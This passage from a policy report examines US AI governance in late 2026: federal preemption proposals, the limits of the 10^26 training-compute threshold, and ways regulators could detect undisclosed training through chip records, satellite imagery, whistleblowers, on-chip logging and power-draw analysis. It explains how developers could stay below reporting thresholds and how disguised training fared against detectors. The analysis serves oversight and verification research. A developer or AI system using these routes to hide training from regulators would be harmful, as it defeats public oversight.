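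The other proposals range from overriding state laws broadly to overriding almost none. OpenAI's blueprint would put the main state laws into federal law and then preempt the states, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls "reverse federalism." Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies, and let the government block unsafe models. The reworked FRONTIER Act would override only less stringent state laws. Under ARI's blueprint, complying with federal law would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal requirement covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups also urged Senate leaders not to trade strong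 state laws for weaker federal standards.

A federal minimum is the best of these approaches for finding hidden training. It would extend registration and audits to companies with no connection to New York or Illinois while still letting states require a training notice. A broad override of state law would make sense only if Congress required such a notice itself, and none of the introduced bills described here does.

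### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Unpassed bills will expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act and the American AI Security Act. Trahan will then be in the majority, which may explain why she is willing to proceed without Obernolte.

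Trump is still president, and he has said that technology companies will be "policing each other." To override a veto, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate, assuming every member votes and no Democrat defects. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, so even a bill Trump was willing to sign would probably need at least four Republicans. Before the election, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) said that a reported bill from Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar appeared to be far from a deal.

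A disclosure requirement has a better chance of passing than a ban, because it burdens companies less and OpenAI has already endorsed government visibility into self-improvement. Sponsors might also attach it to a bill that Trump wants to sign, as lawmakers are trying to do with chip controls in the annual defense bill. Even so, a mandatory federal report on AI-led research seems unlikely to take effect in 2027, since an agency would have to write the measurement rules after Congress passed the law. A state could well require such reports before the federal government does.

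### The four test situations

The executive order would reveal the unreported large run only if the firm chose to offer its model for review before sharing it, and the accord doesn't appear to require any notice to the government. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a large firm that made the run without registering could face heavy daily penalties. A registered firm could make the run without notifying anyone, though an auditor or an IVO might find it in the firm's records. In the series of small improvements, the model would become a frontier model in the seventh round because the bill counts later training. That could require a new firm to register, but it wouldn't require a notice for each round. The developer of the rented or scattered run would have the same duties as if it had used one cluster, and none of the proposals described here would add a report from the four cloud companies.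 ARI's plan would do most to reveal the AI-led research program, since the firm would have to report the growing share of autonomous work every quarter and could face penalties for a knowingly false figure. The reworked FRONTIER Act might do the same, depending on its definitions. A firm that had never started a training run of 10^26 operations would have no duties under either ARI's plan or the FRONTIER Act as introduced, even if AI systems did all of its research.

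## What the 10^26 threshold catches and what falls below it

Most of the duties and proposals described so far begin at 10^26 training operations. The 2023 order and the 2024 federal proposal also set a threshold of 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters. Both thresholds are fixed, while chips get faster and training methods more efficient every year. A developer can now do a lot of important work without reaching either one.

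### How much hardware the cluster threshold means

Chips do arithmetic faster when they store each number in fewer bits. On its product page, NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit numbers. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's data sheet, these speeds assume sparsity and are half as high without it.

The 2024 proposal in the Federal Register set the threshold by a cluster's "theoretical maximum" speed "for AI training, without sparsity." It didn't specify how many bits the numbers used in the calculations should have. The table shows 10^20 divided by the speed of one chip, for the H100 and for Rubin, a current chip for which NVIDIA publishes speeds without sparsity.

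| Chip and number format | Operations per second, one chip | Chips needed for 10^20 per second |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 9.895 × 10^14 | 101,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.979 × 10^15 | 50,500 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 25,000 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 1.75 × 10^16 | 5,700 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 3.5 × 10^16 | 2,900 |

The choice of number format changes how many chips it takes to reach the threshold by a factor of two for the H100 and almost nine for Rubin. NVIDIA puts 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100-megawatt data center, so depending on the format, the threshold could mean a site of about 63 megawatts or one of about 7 megawatts, which is 40 racks.

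The low numbers are probably the correct reading, because the proposal refers to a maximum speed for training and NVIDIA advertises the 4-bit speed as a training speed. But a company could argue that the faster formats are irrelevant because it trains its models in 16-bit arithmetic. Under that reading, a company with 24,000 Rubin chips would fall just under the threshold. If it later switched to 8-bit training, those chips would complete 10^26 operations in a week at 40% of top speed, or in two weeks at 20%.

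An agency could fix this by naming a format. It could also multiply speed by the number of bits, as the November 2026 export rule does. That gives Rubin 64,000 in 16-bit arithmetic and 140,000 in either of the faster formats, so the readings would differ by a factor of about two instead of nine.

### Time and cost

At 40% of its top speed, a cluster exactly at the threshold needs about 29 days for 10^26 operations, so one a tenth as fast needs ten times as long:

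10^26 ÷ (10^19 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days.

In response to the 2024 proposal, Chaudhry suggested a national registry of clusters above 10^19 operations per second, or about 10,000 H100s using 16-bit arithmetic. A cluster of that size would need 116 days to perform 10^26 operations even at full speed, which no real training run reaches. The registry would therefore include owners who could finish a reportable run within a year but not within a quarter.

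To estimate what a run costs, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide the number of operations by what one chip completes in an hour, then multiply by the hourly rent. For H100s using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of top speed and renting for $2 an hour, the calculation is

10^26 ÷ (9.895 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $140 million.

A developer willing to wait can stay far below the cluster threshold without paying more, because a slower cluster uses the same number of chip-hours over a longer period.

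Denain and Wu use rents of $1.50 to $3 an hour, which would put the cost between $105 million and $211 million. Spheron, a company that rents out chips, listed the H100 at $2.65 an hour in November 2026, which gives $186 million, though a customer renting tens of thousands of chips would surely negotiate a lower price. Utilization, the share of top speed that a run achieves, affects the cost more. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining on the H800, a chip with the H100's top speed but slower memory and connections. Combined with their full range of rents, that utilization range gives a cost of $120 million to $560 million.

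Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations and cost around $500 million. The formula, assuming 40% utilization and $2 an hour, gives $700 million. That is close enough to show what sort of organization can afford a reportable run, but too rough to determine whether a particular model crossed the legal threshold.

In the example of the unreported large run, renting the computing for the firm's 1.2 × 10^26 operations would cost about $168 million. In the rented or scattered run, each of the four cloud companies would bill about $42 million. These are small amounts for the largest developers. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and a run at the threshold would take about 0.3% of that. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could cut the H100 bill to around $70 million, which is below the $100 million cost test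 in the original version of New York's law. Under that version, a developer could have passed 10^26 operations without having any duties for the model.

### Which models are above 10^26

Developers rarely publish how much computing they used, so the public depends on outside estimates. Epoch AI keeps a list of models that it believes took at least 10^25 operations to train, with a confidence rating for each estimate.

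| Model | Estimated operations | Confidence rating | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision | Training time, hardware and statements by xAI and Elon Musk |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Comparison with Anthropic's earlier models |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision | Apparently, benchmark scores |

The estimate for Grok-3 is good because its developer discussed the hardware. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI also gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may be on either side of the 10^26 threshold.

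Epoch AI estimates some models' training compute from their benchmark scores, based on how scores rose with compute in models whose training compute is known. When it tested this method by withholding known values and estimating them, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 operations, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is off by up to a factor of 2.2 in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26.

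The hardware evidence for GPT-4.5 suggests a higher number. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilization, the low ends of these ranges give 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the high ends give 5.6 × 10^26. GPT-4.5 is therefore below the threshold by one estimate and above it by the other, although both estimates come from Epoch AI and concern one of the most closely watched models of its time. This is a discouraging example for California's Department of Technology if it wants thresholds that outsiders can verify.

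The list of training compute includes no models from 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives the recent closed models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scores of 166 and 164 on its capabilities index, but the list has no entry for either. As of July 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Someone has probably done a larger run since Grok 4 that isn't publicly known.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above the 10^26 threshold. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 that depends mostly on how much companies invest, and more than 200 by 2030. These projections include only models that become public and count a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one.

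Commerce expected its 2024 rule to cover no more than 15 companies. That estimate may still be about right, since one company can produce many large models. If so, the threshold picks out a small group of very well-funded developers, as intended, but it is much less effective at covering everything important that they do.

### Efficiency gains

A better model design or cleaner training data lets a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. Published estimates of this gain include threefold and sixfold a year. The table applies both rates, and a slower one in case both are too high, to an ability that once took 10^26 operations. The rental costs assume that each H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% utilization.

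| Yearly gain | Gain after three years | Operations then needed | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8× | 1.25 × 10^25 | $18 million |
| 3× | 27× | 3.7 × 10^24 | $5.2 million |
| 6× | 216× | 4.6 × 10^23 | $650,000 |

Small differences in the yearly rate compound, so the two published estimates differ by a factor of eight after three years. The estimates also depend on which tests are used to measure performance, and a gain in predicting text may not fully carry over to skills such as running experiments. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the compute needed to train the model falls far below the threshold. At the threefold rate, a company with 1,000 H100s could train it in about three and a half months.

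Based on evidence from released models, Epoch AI expects abilities that first appear in frontier models to become widely available within a year, in open models that run on a personal computer. An organization willing to stay a year or two behind the leaders may never need a training run large enough to report.

### GPT-5 and reinforcement learning

Developers at the frontier can also stay below the threshold. Each main version of OpenAI's GPT models used to take about 100 times as much computing as the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably used less computing to train GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5, and still produced a better model.

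Until about 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on all later training. New reinforcement learning methods for training reasoning models then made that later training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute, though it warns that the figure comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

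In an example with round numbers, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training can get equal performance by spending $20 million and $2 million instead. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, the old budget buys 1.4 × 10^26 operations and the new one 1.6 × 10^25. A 10^26 rule would have required the developer to report the first model but not the second.

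Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Larger models make each reinforcement-learning experiment slower and more expensive, OpenAI needed more high-quality training tasks, and it faced pressure from competitors. These obstacles are temporary, and Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would take more computing than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers could increase the computing used for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining, it would match pretraining after eight months, and further growth would then quickly raise the total computing used for training.

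So reinforcement learning may eventually push more models back over 10^26, but only under a cumulative count like California's.

### Distillation, tools and computing at the time of use

Distillation can require very little training compute. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. Suppose each exchange contained 2,000 tokens and a company used all of them to train a model with 100 billion active parameters. The standard formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 2.6 × 10^10, or about 1.6 × 10^22 operations, which is less than a five-thousandth of the threshold. Most of the computing behind the new model's ability went into the original model. Epoch AI notes that this can also happen when a developer uses its own large model to write training data for a smaller one, which is one reason it finds training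 compute hard to measure.

A developer can also let a finished model work for longer. Running a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. If 1,000 copies each wrote 100 tokens a second for a year, they would use about 6 × 10^23 operations, not counting the text they read. None of this would count as training unless the developer used the output to adjust a model's weights. The amount of computing needed for such work is also falling quickly. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while computing capacity itself grew only 2.6-fold.

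Giving a model better tools, such as a code editor or software that divides a long task into steps, may involve no training. Heim and Koessler cited a five- to twentyfold gain from improvements after pretraining. With that gain, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with between 1 and 4 × 10^26, and its developer would not have to report it.

### Where OpenAI's computing went

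The largest gap in the threshold is experiments. Developers test hundreds of ideas on small models before committing to a large run, and they train some models they never release. Denain and Wu compare three companies' total spending on computing for research and development with the cost of the final runs behind their released models.

| Company | Spending on research computing | Share spent on final runs |
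|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI therefore spent about $4.5 billion on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. At $2 per H100-hour and 20% utilization, that would buy about 1.6 × 10^27 operations, or sixteen times the reporting threshold. The conversion is very rough because research jobs often leave chips idle and some of the money may have paid for unsuccessful large runs. The $5 billion is also uncertain, because it comes from documents OpenAI showed investors before the end of the year and depends on how Epoch AI spread one research expense over time. But the main finding doesn't depend on precise figures, since final runs were a minority of spending at all three companies.

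GPT-5's final training run probably used less computing than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. An official who received only training notices would have seen a smaller run and might have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down.

The AI-led research program could also avoid the threshold this way. If a firm's AI systems run 1,000 experiments at 10^23 operations each, they use 10^26 operations in total, but each experiment uses only a thousandth of the threshold amount. Renting the computing power for each one costs about $140,000. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will devote 35% of its computing to research experiments and 20% to generating training data once AI systems automate its research. Final training runs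 take a smaller share. This forecast fits the spending data, and OpenAI's researchers were already rapidly increasing their use of coding agents by autumn 2026.

### The case for a compute threshold, and Hooker's case against it

Heim and Koessler defended compute only as a cheap first filter, not as the sole basis for deciding what precautions a developer must take. If the filter flags a harmless model, the developer has to complete some paperwork.

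Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models often overtake larger ones, and a count of training operations leaves out much of what developers do to improve a model after training. She also thought policymakers overestimated how well anyone could predict which abilities would appear at which scale. If governments used thresholds anyway, she wanted them to change as the field did and to be used alongside an index combining several indicators of risk.

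GPT-5 supports Hooker's argument that less computing can produce a better model. Her criticism applies most strongly to laws that treat models below the threshold as safe. It applies less to a training notice, which doesn't have to predict how dangerous a model will be. A government might reasonably want to know that an organization is spending $140 million on a single run, whatever the resulting model can do. For finding undisclosed training, the threshold's important weakness is that it misses too many runs, and Heim and Koessler's point that false alarms do little harm doesn't address that.

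A rising threshold could make this worse. In April 2024, Epoch AI suggested that thresholds might have to rise as more models crossed them. Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. If the threshold rose at that rate while efficiency improved threefold a year, an ability that took exactly the threshold amount of compute this year would take only a fifteenth of next year's threshold. Officials would keep receiving a manageable number of reports, but developers could train models with abilities that had worried officials a year earlier without having to report them.

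Lowering the threshold would cover many more models. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 operations, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above that level by the end of 2028. An agency could handle a few hundred short notices, but if efficiency triples each year, a tenfold reduction would offset only about two years of gains. The thousand experiments at 10^23 operations would also remain far below the new threshold.

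### Other triggers for a report

A cumulative count, like California's, catches the series of small improvements if the original model was already large. The firm in that example begins at 8 × 10^25 operations and crosses the threshold in the seventh round. If more efficient methods let it begin at 10^25 instead, it would need more than thirty rounds of the same size, which would take over two and a half years at one round a month. Cumulative counting is still better than counting each run separately, but its advantage will shrink as training becomes more efficient.

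Spending on research computing is a better reporting trigger than the size of a training run for finding experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent more than $100 million in a year, but by Denain and Wu's estimates their final runs cost only about $32 million and $27 million. Either company could have put all of its final-run money into one model and still fallen well short of 10^26 operations. Neither company is American, but an American company of the same size could do a great deal of research without owing any reports under current state laws.

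Several of the laws and bills described earlier apply a spending test only to developers that have also begun a run of 10^26 operations. ARI's plan has that condition, as did New York's original law. A standalone spending test would cover distillation, reinforcement learning and small experiments without defining each of them, and officials could check it against invoices. But a company that owns its chips pays no rent, so the law would have to assign a value to their use. Prices also change, which is a reason to count chip-hours, adjusted for each chip's speed, instead of dollars. The law would also have to separate research from serving customers. Epoch AI couldn't determine how OpenAI distinguished "training" from "research" computing, so companies would need a common rule.

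Capability tests come closest to measuring what governments care about. They also work well for released models, because outsiders can test a model even when they can't estimate its training compute, as Epoch AI's scores for GPT-6 Astra show. For an unreleased model, officials would have only the developer's own results, and they would have none before training. The performance thresholds suggested in 2024 have the same problem. A fixed capability threshold would also cover more people over time. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight model trails closed models in cyber ability by only six or seven months, so a threshold set at today's frontier could soon apply to anyone who downloads and fine-tunes a leading open-weight model.

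The most sensible arrangement is to keep 10^26 operations as the trigger for early notice of a large run and add a separate trigger for a company's total research computing. If the second trigger were set at $100 million a year, it would cover a company that kept about 5,700 H100s busy all year at $2 per GPU-hour. That company would report periodically on what it used the computing for, but would not have to report each experiment. ARI's plan already contains most of such a report. Congress would have to drop the plan's 10^26 condition and count experiments, as well as training, toward its $100 million threshold.

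## How a missing or false report could be discovered

Every reporting duty described so far begins with a statement by the developer. To discover a false or missing statement, officials need evidence from another source. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides this work into confirming that a developer used its declared computing as it claimed and making sure that it has no undeclared computing.

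A satellite image can show that a large data center exists, but not that anyone is training a model there. Power meter readings may reveal training, but not what the model is for. To learn whether employees or AI systems were directing the work, officials would need records of who made the decisions, or accounts from people who took part in them.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open | US law in early December 2026 |
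|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing developers' and cluster owners' reports | A missing cluster, or computing that no report explains | What the unexplained computing was for | None; the 2023 order's cluster reports ended with the order |
| Chip sales records | Who bought how many chips | Who uses them | Reports on some exports only |
| Satellite images and permits | Where large data centers are, and roughly how powerful | The user and the work | Local permits, often public; nothing specific to AI |
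| Employees | The purpose of a project and who directs it | Anything no willing employee knows about | Protection for some employees under state law |
| Inspection and subpoena | Most of what a company's own records contain | Companies that officials have no reason to suspect | Available case by case |
| Embedded evaluators | Daily practice inside a company | Companies that haven't let them in | None; voluntary pledges |
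| Technical verification | That particular chips were training, and possibly on what | Chips outside the system | None |

### Comparing two sets of reports

Suppose cluster owners still had to report their capacity, and the fictional company Larkspur were the only user of a cluster with a top speed of 10^20 operations per second. Larkspur reports a run of 2 × 10^26 operations lasting from August 1 to November 20. An official compares the run and cluster reports for the third quarter.

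| Third quarter | Operations |
|---|---|
| Cluster at full speed for 92 days | 7.9 × 10^26 |
| Cluster at 40% of top speed | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| Declared training, August 1 to September 30 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Unexplained | 2.1 × 10^26 |

The unexplained computing would be enough for a second run as large as the declared one, but Larkspur may have done nothing wrong. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and serving customers. If Larkspur did the same, serving customers would account for 1.6 × 10^26 of the unexplained operations, and experiments could easily account for the other 5 × 10^25.

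An official would find a large gap between total computing and the computing used for final training runs at almost every honest developer. Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for 10–23% of research spending. At that rate, a company that devotes half its computing to research would put only about 5–11% of its total computing into final runs.

The 40% figure is also a guess. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning typically uses only 5–20% of a chip's top speed. If Larkspur's cluster averaged 15% over the quarter, it completed about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the gap almost disappears.

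The comparison is much more useful when the reported training exceeds what the declared clusters could have done, because customer use and experiments can't explain that gap. Suppose Larkspur reported the same training but its only declared cluster had a top speed of 10^19 operations per second. Even at full speed, that cluster could have completed just 7.9 × 10^25 operations in the quarter, so Larkspur must have used machines that nobody had reported.

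Officials could learn something from an ordinary gap only if owners broke down their chip-hours into training, experiments and serving customers. They could then check the customer share against sales records, since a company that claims to use half its computing to serve customers should have matching revenue and traffic. A cloud company's report would be more useful than the developer's own breakdown because the cloud company has less reason to hide the developer's work, though it often can't tell what the developer is computing.

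### Chip sales and ownership

If a company that had never reported a cluster bought 50,000 advanced chips, the sales record would give officials a reason to ask about it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a MIRI report, favors tracking chips over searching for secret data centers. Few companies can make advanced chips, so there are few places to monitor, while developers may increasingly spread training across many data centers.

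The public has no complete record of AI chip sales. Epoch AI says that companies don't disclose exact sales for most AI chips, so it estimates them from revenue and other company statements. These estimates are useful for the industry as a whole but don't identify every buyer.

Even a complete list of chip buyers would not identify all the developers, because most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. Industry totals don't identify individual developers either, because OpenAI used only about 10–15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Sales records would help most with the unreported large run, where the firm owns its data center. For the rented or scattered run, they would lead to the four cloud companies, which officials would then have to ask about their customers.

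Under the November 2026 rule, the United States collects some of this information for chips exported to five countries, but it has no equivalent rule for chips that stay in the United States.

### Satellite images and permits

A large AI data center is hard to conceal. It gives off so much heat that most of its cooling equipment has to sit outdoors, usually near rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Epoch AI looks for all three in satellite images, after getting leads from news reports, company announcements and social media. It then estimates a site's power from the type and size of the cooling equipment, and its computing capacity from the chips the owner probably installed.

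Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at one building in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Using a model, it estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what the water flow stated in a permit implies. Epoch AI could check its cooling estimates against the true capacity in two cases, and both were nearly exact. Its estimates of the computing equipment's power are rougher, and it expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

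Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts the whole site at the equivalent of 199,000 H100 chips. At the 8-bit speed Epoch AI uses, that is about 3.9 × 10^20 operations per second, nearly four times the 2023 order's threshold for clusters. If that threshold were still in force and Omaha were not on the list of reported clusters, an official could tell from public evidence that a report was probably missing. But public evidence can identify a building and its owner without establishing who runs what inside it. *Google Omaha* marks the site's user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative."

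Epoch AI's database is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that it contained 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% range of 30–79%. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) generally includes sites planned for about 100 megawatts or more. A cluster of Rubin chips can pass the old federal threshold at 63 megawatts or less, so some reportable clusters would be too small for the list. The ranking also shows how much power a site can draw, not how much it uses. The largest site, New Carlisle in Indiana, has about 1,037 megawatts of computing capacity and would rank the same if half its chips were idle.

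Few public estimates exist to compare with Epoch AI's. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions another model, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells its results to companies. A federal agency could buy the same satellite images and add tax and electricity records, which would probably give it better estimates than any outsider has, but no AI law requires an agency to do this.

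### Employees, inspectors and embedded evaluators

People inside a company can explain what a project is for, which can't be determined from images and sales records. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, because they need no new technology. They also suggest interviewing staff, since inconsistent answers may reveal a violation. They say the effectiveness of both methods is unclear and depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they can lie.

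AI-led research could make employees less able to expose a missing or false report. If AI systems choose and run most experiments, fewer employees will have direct knowledge of each one, and nobody may know the whole program well enough to report it. Employees might still notice a general change in the pace of research, as METR recognized when it suggested surveying them about the speed of AI progress. State law protects some employees who report violations or serious dangers, but an undisclosed training run often doesn't qualify as either.

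Inspections could uncover a missing or false report without anyone coming forward. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while many technical methods need years of development. Counting chips would expose an undeclared cluster at a known site. To learn how the chips had been used, an inspector would also need job logs, invoices and internal messages.

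Federal officials have inspection powers under the Defense Production Act, and state attorneys general can issue subpoenas in investigations. These powers are strong, but an official has to decide which company to investigate, and there is no program of routine visits to AI clusters. Satellite estimates and employee reports are therefore useful even when they can't prove a violation themselves. For example, an estimate that is off by 40% can still justify a request for the records that would prove one.

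An evaluator who works inside the company could notice a run while it is under way. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators in its offices, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator would be much more likely than the yearly auditor in Illinois's law to see a project before it ended. An embedded evaluator may also be the best check on the AI-led research program, because they could watch who proposes experiments, who approves them and how long approvals take.

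How much the evaluators find will depend on their access. They would need the job logs for every cluster the company uses, including rented ones, and a list of unreleased models to check against those logs. They would also need permission to tell the government what they found. Neither pledge is a legal duty, so a company could narrow the access or end it. Evaluators at the two willing companies also can't reveal anything about other companies. The federal proposals for licensed verifiers and "employee-like access" would solve some of these problems, but Congress hasn't passed any of them.

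### Shavit's plan for inspecting chips

Researchers have also looked for ways to verify training using evidence from the machines that ran it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a 2022 language model, is the most detailed early proposal. Its four-step plan would let inspectors detect large training runs without reading a developer's data or model.

1. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory. It also records a hash, a short code computed from the copy that would no longer match if anyone altered it.
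2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a list of all those the developer owns. They read the hashes and look for signs of physical tampering.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The two sides verify it securely, without repeating the whole run.

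Inspectors need only one incriminating chip, so a small sample can be enough. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and the law sets a limit of 1.27 × 10^26 operations. Copies saved before the limit prove nothing, because the developer could have stopped there. Shavit therefore calculates the chance of catching a run that goes on to double the limit. Completing the second half in 30 days takes about 49,000 chips at full speed, so a randomly chosen chip has a 49% chance of having taken part. If chips save a copy every ten days on average, a chip that took part has a 95% chance of having saved at least one during that time. One inspection therefore succeeds with a probability of about 0.49 × 0.95, or 47%. Four inspections all fail with a probability of about

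(1 − 0.47)^4 ≈ 0.08,

so they find the run about 92% of the time. Shavit's own count for a 90% chance is slightly higher, at 60 inspections a year, or about five a month.

The number rises steeply for smaller runs. These are Shavit's figures for the same 100,000 chips.

| Limit, in training operations | Inspections needed per year |
|---|---|
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 |
| 2.56 × 10^24 | 2,980 |
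| 3.14 × 10^23 | 24,300 |

Each round in the series of small improvements takes 3 × 10^24 operations, so catching a single round would require thousands of inspections a year. Inspectors could do better by reading the transcripts they already had, because a transcript should show where the starting weights came from, which links each round to the one before. The method isn't practical for finding individual experiments of 10^23 operations.

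Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10^25 operations worldwide, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. The estimate assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, which is equivalent to 30 million H100s. Epoch AI has counted 20 million H100 equivalents, so the comparison still holds.

Shavit's plan rests on doubtful assumptions: a complete list of chips, secure logging on each of them, and a reliable way to recognize a false transcript. Shavit wrote that many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features and that it might be impossible to add them. The logging software also couldn't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. Shavit presented the plan as an outline with unsolved problems. If researchers solved them, inspectors could learn a run's size,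 data and methods, but the transcript might not show whether an engineer or an AI system had chosen them.

### Accounting for chip-hours

Scher and Thiergart develop a related idea, compute accounting, in which a data center records what its chips do, verifiers confirm as many entries as they can, and the owner shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a prohibited run. This would fix the main weakness of comparing reports, because Larkspur would have to support its claim that customers and experiments used the missing 2.1 × 10^26 operations. Verifiers could rerun samples of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust, but nobody has built one for this purpose.

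Scher and Thiergart are also optimistic about restricting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other and very slow links to everything else. The group could still run a model that answers customers' questions, which takes little outside communication, but couldn't be used efficiently in a large training run. Officials would then know, without monitoring every job, that this part of the cluster was unsuitable for such a run. Scher and Thiergart say this probably needs only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access to the machines.

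Most of their other methods need years of research. They thought engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG, a secure processor that monitors an AI chip, in under two years. About a year and a half later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described the broader FlexHEG project as at an early design stage.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that one failure needn't defeat the whole system: security features in chips, devices that record network traffic, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. They judge that operators could probably get around the first three, which are technical, until researchers make substantial progress. The other three rely on people and could give some assurance with little preparation. Both reports have international agreements in mind,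 where the suspected violator may be a government with its own hackers. A domestic regulator would face a weaker opponent in a company, and could punish it for refusing access. Simpler methods might therefore work sooner inside the United States than between countries.

### Tests of technical methods since 2025

Power readings have produced the most encouraging results. During training, power use rises and falls about once a second because thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current in a chip's power cables and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy.

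In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of current from a GPU, the type of chip most AI developers use. He fitted a statistical model only to recordings of permitted work, when the chip was idle or answering requests. The statistical model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the chip was training an AI model, including those where he had tried to disguise the training. This approach is promising because a verifier needn't predict what cheating will look like. But it depends on the reference recording containing only permitted work. If the operator trains an AI model during that recording, the statistical model can later miss training without any sign that something is wrong.

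A meter for a whole building would be easier to install than one on every chip. The method in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Over a full day, it still detected at least 87% of runs under the most effective disguise tested, which increased the computing needed by 93–267% in small experiments. These detection rates are high, but the building's power data was simulated. The method also detects a regular rhythm in power use rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm can trigger a false alarm.

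Recognizing training is easier than measuring how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computing. Such readings might therefore give an official reason to look more closely at a cluster, but they couldn't establish that a run had passed 10^26 operations.

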